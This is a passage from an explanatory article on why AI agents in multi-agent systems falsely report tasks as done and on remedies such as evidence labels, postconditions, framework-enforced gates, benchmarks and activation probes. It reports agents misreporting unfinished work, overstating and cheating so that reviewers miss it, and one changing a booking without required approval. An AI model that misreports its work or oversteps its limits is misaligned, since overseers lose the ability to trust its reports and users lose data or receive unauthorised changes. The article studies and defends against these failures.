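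The test used 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie, for example about test results, files or human approvals. Receivers using PCM accepted 10 of the lies, or 1.4 percent. Under plain A2A, which has no such check, they accepted all 712. In all ten cases, the sender cited a genuine but outdated test pass, from before the code changed and the tests failed. PCM's designer also built the benchmark, so independent tests might find other weaknesses.

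Version 0.1 of the protocol covers only claims that tests passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a server, or that it wrote a file. A row count would need a new type with its own checking rules. Even a "proven" test claim shows only that a certain command ran and ended successfully, and some testing programs end successfully when their settings select no tests. PCM also can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to show. A receiver who can't see the full trace therefore has to trust the agent's "not done" field.

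A framework's records can also have gaps. *Agent Observability Fidelity Findings Summary (2026-05)* describes a common logging standard that by default keeps at most 128 events for each recorded operation. If that limit caused the event containing A's row count to be left out, a framework that searched the log would not find the count and might reject a truthful label. In such cases, the framework should write "record incomplete" instead of "not observed".

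Pointers help even when the agent chooses its own labels, because they make false labels quick to expose. Suppose, with invented figures, that acting on a false claim wastes 100 minutes and searching A's trace takes 20. Under the earlier rule, B should then check only claims that are more than 20 percent likely to be wrong. If a pointer leads straight to the tool output and cuts the check to 1 minute, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Pointers also make spot checks practical. An orchestrator that follows each pointer with a probability of one in ten has a 65 percent chance of catching an agent that attaches ten false labels.

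A pointer can lead to a real record that doesn't support the claim. In one of PCM's examples, an agent gives the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that only reads a file. A person approves the call, and the agent then cites the approval as permission for a refund. The pointer should therefore lead to the record itself, not to the agent's name for it. *Evidence for scientific and operational claims*, the documentation policy of the scientific software project mmml, also requires evidence for a numerical claim to measure the stated quantity, so a row count can support a claim about 10,000 records but an exit code can't.

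### What labels cost

A's entries in the seven fields take about 100 tokens, compared with two or three for "migration done". One claim labelled this way would lengthen a 1,000-token summary by about a tenth, and ten would double it. If a lookup agent returns a single line of 50 to 100 tokens, one labelled claim could at least double the report's length.

Evidence doesn't have to take up the model's context if a program checks it. A typical PCM message with one claim is 4 to 6 kilobytes, which would take a model many tokens to read, but the receiver's software verifies it in about a millisecond and can pass only the verdict to the model. Agent Evidence similarly recommends that records point to large files instead of copying them.

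The attention that labels require is harder to reduce. If every sentence has a label, most labels will not affect the next step, and a reader may start to skip them. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* advises agents to mark uncertainty only where it affects a decision, a test plan or a risk. A subagent often doesn't know what the next step is, so the orchestrator should name the claims it needs when it assigns the work. For A, the only such claim would have been that all 10,000 records were in the new table.

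### Whether labels reduce errors

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether labelled claims keep their meaning when passed from agent to agent. They used claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted, taken from a fact-checking dataset, and passed each one through five agents in turn. In one version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, each agent also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them with the claim. Another model then judged whether the claim's meaning had changed.

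| After five agents | Text only | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim unchanged in meaning, same model throughout | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Claim unchanged in meaning, five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported details as a share of the text, same model throughout | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported details as a share of the text, five different models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The effect is large, but the labels may not have caused all of it. Agents in the labelled version also had to return the claim in a separate field of a structured form, which may have encouraged them to copy it word for word. Cao and Dou didn't test the form without the labels, or any label on its own. All five models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters.

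Models also sometimes damaged the labels. In the chain of five different models, Mistral 7B returned all the fields correctly in only 64.6 percent of cases. This is a reason to let the framework carry the labels between messages, so that a model can't drop or alter them.

The experiment measured whether a claim stayed the same, but not whether that led anyone to a better decision. If a false "migration done" reaches B unchanged and with its label intact, the label helps only if B acts on it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements for successful communication: the format has to preserve the necessary information, the sender has to select the right evidence, and the receiver has to use it correctly. Labels mainly help with the first requirement.

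*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) provides the closest evidence on receivers. It reports that several models approved actions far more often when a message no longer marked the permission for those actions as unverified, while other models hardly responded to the mark.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether labels such as "observed" and "inferred" reduce errors among agents that act on completion claims. No one seems to have measured how accurately agents label their own claims, either. A direct test would give receiving agents the same true and false reports, with and without a stated basis, and count how often they went ahead when they should have checked and how often they delayed finished work.

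## Checking the result instead of the report

Even when an agent labels its report well, the receiver still has to trust the agent. In other remedies, the agent's "done" only triggers a check, and the task counts as finished when the check passes. The check tests a postcondition, which is a testable statement that must be true of the world if the task is done.

### A postcondition for the migration

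For agent A's copy job, the postcondition could have two parts:

1. The old table and the new table each hold 10,000 records.
2. A checksum of the records in the old table equals the same checksum of the records in the new one.

A checksum is a short value that a program calculates from data. Changing the data almost certainly changes the value, so two tables with equal checksums almost certainly hold the same records. If the tables have different layouts, the program can sort the records by customer number and calculate each checksum from only the fields the tables share.

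The count alone would have revealed the 600 missing records, but not a copy that lacked 600 records and contained another 600 twice, or one that garbled every accented name. The checksum catches both faults, although it doesn't show how large they are. The fixed figure of 10,000 is also necessary because the counts and checksums would match if a fault had emptied both tables.

Neither condition checks for damage elsewhere. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 tasks such as scheduling and file management, compares the whole environment before and after a run, so it detects changes to unrelated items. A third condition for the migration could be that every other table is unchanged.

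The orchestrator should write the postcondition when it assigns the task. If the agent wrote the postcondition after finishing, it might choose something it already knew to be true, such as "the copy command ended without an error".

### Where the framework enforces it

The check protects the records only if B can't delete anything until it passes. The framework could manage the handoff like this:

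1. A reports "migration done". The framework marks the task as "claimed", and B's task stays blocked.
2. The framework stops the website from writing to the old table. It then runs the counts and checksums itself, through an account that A can't use.
3. If everything matches, the framework marks the task as completed and gives B permission to delete the old table.
4. If something doesn't match, the task stays open, and A receives the two counts, 10,000 and 9,400.

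In the original story, B had permission to delete the table from the start, so a mistaken message from the orchestrator was enough to cause the loss. Here, the same message would have no effect.

The "claimed" status resembles the AI Engineer talk's suggestion to replace the yes-or-no completion field with a record. In the talk's example, an agent has proposed a code change and reported that the tests and documentation are complete, but independent verification and approval to merge are pending.

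Some frameworks already support such a check. Agentic Software Engineering's *Verify*, a guide for developers, describes several options for coding agents. A developer can prompt the agent to run the check, but the agent then decides whether it passed. In Claude Code, the developer can instead set a goal condition, which a separate evaluator tests after every turn, or add a stop hook, which runs a scripted test. The migration check belongs in a script because comparing two numbers requires no judgment.

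### Ten announced repairs

The ten repair announcements that Lei and Lei checked came from AITRAP, a live platform with 19 agents. One privileged agent coordinates the others and announces repairs to the platform's code. Between 31 August and 12 October 2026 it sent 179 announcements, in which the researchers identified 18 distinct repairs or passed checks. Eight of these concerned the system's behaviour, which they couldn't verify by reading the code. They tested the other ten against three mechanical criteria:

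| Criterion | What it tests | Claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| File date | The named file changed at or after the time of the announcement | 7 of 10 |
| Code in place | The named file contains the safeguard that the agent said it had added | 6 of 10 |
| Enough information | The announcement gives a file path and a keyword to search for | 8 of 10 |

The second criterion comes closest to a postcondition, and four claims failed it. Lei and Lei rightly conclude that an agent's "PASS" is a claim that needs independent verification, but their data support this less strongly than the 40 percent failure rate suggests.

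Two of the four failures were the wrong-file cases mentioned earlier. In a third, the safeguard was in a file with the right name, but in a directory the search didn't cover. In the fourth, the researchers later found the setting in a file with the announced name, and they can't reproduce the original verdict because they didn't record the rule behind it. The study therefore shows that the announcements often gave the wrong location and that the check itself was sometimes wrong, but not that any of the ten repairs was missing.

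The file-date criterion is even weaker. An agent that repairs a file, tests it and then announces the repair will fail because the file changed before the announcement, while a file that someone edited after the announcement for an unrelated reason will pass.

With only ten cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 12 to 74 percent. Lei and Lei point out that the ten are all the claims of this kind on the platform, but that doesn't help estimate the rate elsewhere. They were also checking an agent that one of them operates. They read the code without running it, so even the six confirmed repairs might not work.

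As with the proof verifier's rejections, a reader needed the basis for each verdict: the rule, the directories searched and the time.

### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks judged by the final records

Microsoft's ThinkingBox provides much more evidence. In this test environment, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses tools that change business records. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

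The test for this task compares the final database with the correct one. The booking must contain the request, and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution. The test doesn't prescribe a sequence of steps, because an agent might read the ticket first or skip an unnecessary lookup and still do the job correctly. The agent must also tell the traveller that the room isn't guaranteed. The database doesn't record this, so a language model answers a single yes-or-no question about the agent's reply.

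*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models on 507 such tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Only 30 tasks include a question about the reply in their grading, and the other 477 are graded on the database alone.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports 79,853 failures in 121,680 attempts by twelve of the models. In 67 percent of the failures, the agent had used at least one tool that changes records, received no explicit error in its last tool result, and indicated in its final message that the work was complete. Someone reading only the conversation and the log of tool calls could easily have accepted these runs as successes.

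In the published counts, looking complete was weak evidence that a run had succeeded. About 53,700 failed runs looked complete, and 41,827 runs succeeded. Even if every successful run looked complete, at least 56 percent of the runs that looked complete had failed. The tasks are difficult and some of the models are weak, so this figure doesn't apply to agents in general.

The final database was wrong in 99 percent of the failures. A field held the wrong value in 78 percent, the agent had made a change nobody asked for in 43 percent, and a required change was missing in 25 percent. One run can have several of these faults. A check that looks only for the requested change can easily miss unrequested ones, so the migration needs a condition about the other tables.

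An agent's past success can't replace the check either. Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once, but only 68 on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completed 401 at least once and 241 every time. An orchestrator that stopped checking after an agent's first success would still receive many failed runs.

Microsoft also used the check to train the model Qwen3.8-27B on tasks outside the benchmark. The model received a reward only when the final records were right and any question about the reply had the right answer. The number of tasks it completed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107 after training. In one task, company policy required a manager's approval before the agent could change a hotel booking. The original model changed the booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller that it was done. The trained model never changed the booking.

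This kind of reward should also remove the incentive to write a convincing report of unfinished work, and that incentive may be one cause of false completion claims. However, the before-and-after results measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether the model's reports became more accurate.

ThinkingBox's tasks are synthetic, and its designers know the starting records, the correct final records and every way the agent can change them. Most real systems lack this advantage. The migration is unusual because the old table provides a complete correct result to compare with. For most jobs, a developer has to write conditions without one. Microsoft warns that such checks cover only what the people who wrote them thought to specify.

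### Detecting a false report from the model's activations

Xu and colleagues built MCAIR to detect unfaithful completion reports by examining the model that writes them. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to estimate from the activations whether the agent would claim a completion that its trace doesn't support.

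The probe combines activations from three parts of a run: the first step, which contains the task; the two or three steps before the report, with more weight on later ones; and the step that produces the report. It can score an unfinished run by using the current step in place of the final one. On average, runs that ended in a false report had higher scores even before the agent wrote the report, so a framework could intervene early.

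The researchers collected 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 940 of the runs ended in an unfaithful report. On held-out tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judge reached 0.82 to 0.85, but the judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini, which are well behind current models.

The tasks may also make detection easier than it would be in practice. All of the unfaithful reports came from tasks with a broken tool or missing source, while some of the faithful ones came from runs in which everything worked. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting that something had gone wrong in the run, without detecting that the report was unfaithful. The judges could use the same clue, so comparing the probe with the judges is still informative.

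When the score exceeded a threshold, MCAIR prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct its course or its report. The researchers tested this with two of the models and three prompts: one with pressure to finish, a neutral one, and one with a request for honesty about failures. Averaged over the six combinations, the share of unfaithful reports fell from 57 to 16 percent. The honesty prompt alone lowered the share to 33 percent for Qwen3-8B and 38 percent for Gemma3-12B, and adding MCAIR lowered it further, to 10 and 14 percent.

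MCAIR probably wouldn't have helped the 600 customers. A's report matched what A had seen, and there was no sign of the row limit in its trace. The probe detects reports that go beyond the agent's evidence, so it would be more useful against overclaims like those in OverclaimBench. It also requires access to the model's activations, which developers don't have for most commercial models or for agents run by other organisations.

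### Two designs in use

Some developers already build systems in which an agent's report doesn't close a task. *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes AirlineTurnaround, which coordinates 20 steps for preparing an aircraft between flights. It has five levels of agents, from one that manages the whole procedure down to those that each do a single job, such as connecting ground power. Language models decide what to do next, while ordinary Python programs carry out the operations and return the new state.

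Each critical action has a validation gate that requires a particular return value, such as a status containing the word "connected". If the value is missing, the system retries the action. The agent can't pass the gate just by writing that the work is done, as long as the gate reads the program's output.

Cognizant also describes an early version in which the manager handed an entire 20-step procedure to a single operator agent and waited for the result. The operator often stopped after the first successful subtask and reported that all 20 steps were finished. The manager couldn't see the individual steps, so it couldn't detect the error. Cognizant solved this by having the manager run the procedure itself.

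The gates still depend on careful wording, because if the test for "connected" is a plain text search, a status of "disconnected" will pass. The return value shows only what the program recorded, so a gate for a real aircraft would need a sensor reading to show that power was flowing. Cognizant warns that an agent can misread or overwrite the stored state, and that an orchestrator may continue before a slow subagent has finished. Its tutorial is an account of debugging and gives no failure rates with or without the gates.

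The second design separates doing a task from deciding whether it is complete. Hinshelwood (2026), in *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, describes an agent that reported every task complete when half of the tests were missing. He attributes the problem to an arrangement in which only the agent that did the work had a say in whether it was finished. He proposes having an independent check of something observable make that decision instead.

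Hinshelwood would also turn other constraints into gates, such as tests that always run and checks that data has the required format. The system should record a run that stops early as stopped, so that nobody mistakes it for a finished one, and log every consequential automated decision. B's task would then depend on the two tables, and agent A's report of "migration done" would have no effect on it.

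A week later, Hinshelwood (2026), in *The AI Decided Is Not an Explanation*, objected to the word "lied" because it attributes an intention to the machine instead of explaining the false output. He wants incident records to name the controls involved and the people responsible for access and risk. In the migration, writing "agent A lied" would be wrong and would give the company nothing to repair. A fault it can correct is that B could delete the old table before anyone had compared the records.

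Microsoft's team for Copilot Cowork, a product that carries out office tasks, works on a similar principle. According to Microsoft, nine engineers merged 1,211 code changes in one day in October 2026, most of them written by agents. The agents could propose changes but couldn't decide what was allowed. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, and the engineers focused on risky changes and disagreements between reviewers. Before an agent writes any code, the team requires a specification of what the change does, how people will know that it works and what it must not break, and the last two amount to a postcondition.

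### How a check can fail

Some goals have no postcondition that a program can test. If an orchestrator asks for a summary of the causes of a chip shortage, a script can confirm that the file exists, cites sources and has working links, but not that it identifies the right causes. A developer can test the testable parts and leave the rest to a person or another model, as ThinkingBox does with its question about the traveller's room. The status should name the parts that passed, since a bare "verified" would be as ambiguous as "done".

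Models are imperfect reviewers even of work they had no part in. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that reviewing models can be surprisingly gullible. When an agent cheated and overstated its work, the run accomplished less but looked better, and reviewers missed much more of the cheating when they weren't told to look for it. These are one researcher's observations, not a controlled measurement, but they fit the poor results of language-model judges in Advani's tests. A reviewer should therefore get a specific question and the evidence needed to answer it, preferably without the worker's own assessment of the job.

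A verifier can also share the worker's mistake. Suppose A's row limit is a setting in software that the checking script also uses to read the database. If the script counts records by fetching them, it will fetch 9,400 from each table, and the counts and checksums will match. Only a comparison with the fixed figure of 10,000 will reveal the fault, because that figure didn't come through the same software.

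*Don't let the agent grade its own homework*, a developer's note, argues that an agent's check of its own work inherits any misunderstanding that caused the failure, and recommends that verification come from "somewhere the work didn't". The AI Engineer talk suggests using a different model, such as OpenAI's Codex to check code that Claude wrote. That may avoid some shared errors, but two models with the same faulty instructions can still agree on the wrong result. For the migration, a separate way of reading the tables would help more than a second model.

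A check can also go stale, for instance if a customer signs up between the comparison and the deletion. The company can prevent this by stopping writes to the old table until B has finished. If it can't, the database should repeat the comparison and delete the table in one operation that no other change can interrupt.

Old evidence can be mistaken for new in the same way. *How do you keep agents from lying*, another developer's account, describes a test that counted a claimed success only if it came with a valid proof from the system. Each proof had to carry a time within the current round, so that agents couldn't reuse one from an earlier run, and differ from every other proof, so that they couldn't use one success several times. All 53 successes in the final record met these conditions.

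If an agent can edit the records that a check reads, it can falsify them, so the check needs to read a source the agent can't edit.

Checks can also reject good work. If a customer signs up while A is copying, the old table will hold 10,001 records and the check will fail, even though A copied everything it was asked to. Someone then has to find out why. If this happens often, people may start to override the check, including when records really are missing.

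### When a check pays

The earlier rule for when to check assumed a check that always catches the fault. Real checks miss some. With p as the chance that "done" is false, L as the loss and c as the cost of checking, a check that catches a share d of false claims saves on average

p × d × L − c.

In the earlier example, where agents report half of their unfinished subtasks as done, p is 11 percent. If acting on a false claim leads to 100 minutes of repairs and the check catches 80 percent of false claims, checking avoids 0.11 × 0.8 × 100 minutes of repairs per report on average, or about 9 minutes. A check that takes 2 minutes therefore saves a net of nearly 7 minutes per report.

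The same check stops being worthwhile when p falls below c / (d × L), which is 2.5 percent here. In Advani's data, about 0.4 percent of the telecom agents' success claims were false, so each check would take 2 minutes and save about 20 seconds of repairs on average.

False alarms reduce the time saved, but often only slightly. If the check wrongly rejects 5 percent of true claims and each false alarm takes 20 minutes to resolve, false alarms add an average of 0.9 minutes of work per report, and the check still saves about 6 minutes.

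Someone also has to write the check. If that takes 30 minutes and each use saves nearly 7, the check has saved more time than it took to write by the fifth use. Writing one may not be worthwhile for a one-off job with a small possible loss, but it almost certainly is for a step that every job goes through. For the migration, writing the count takes a minute or two, and the possible loss is 600 customers' records.

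A second check is worth less than the first. After a report passes the first check, the chance that it is false falls from 11 to about 2.4 percent, ignoring false alarms. If a second check catches 80 percent of the remaining false reports, it avoids an average of about 1.9 minutes of repairs, slightly less than the 2 minutes it takes to run. If a missed false report led to 10,000 minutes of repairs instead of 100, the second check would avoid more than three hours on average. These estimates assume that the two checks don't tend to miss the same errors.
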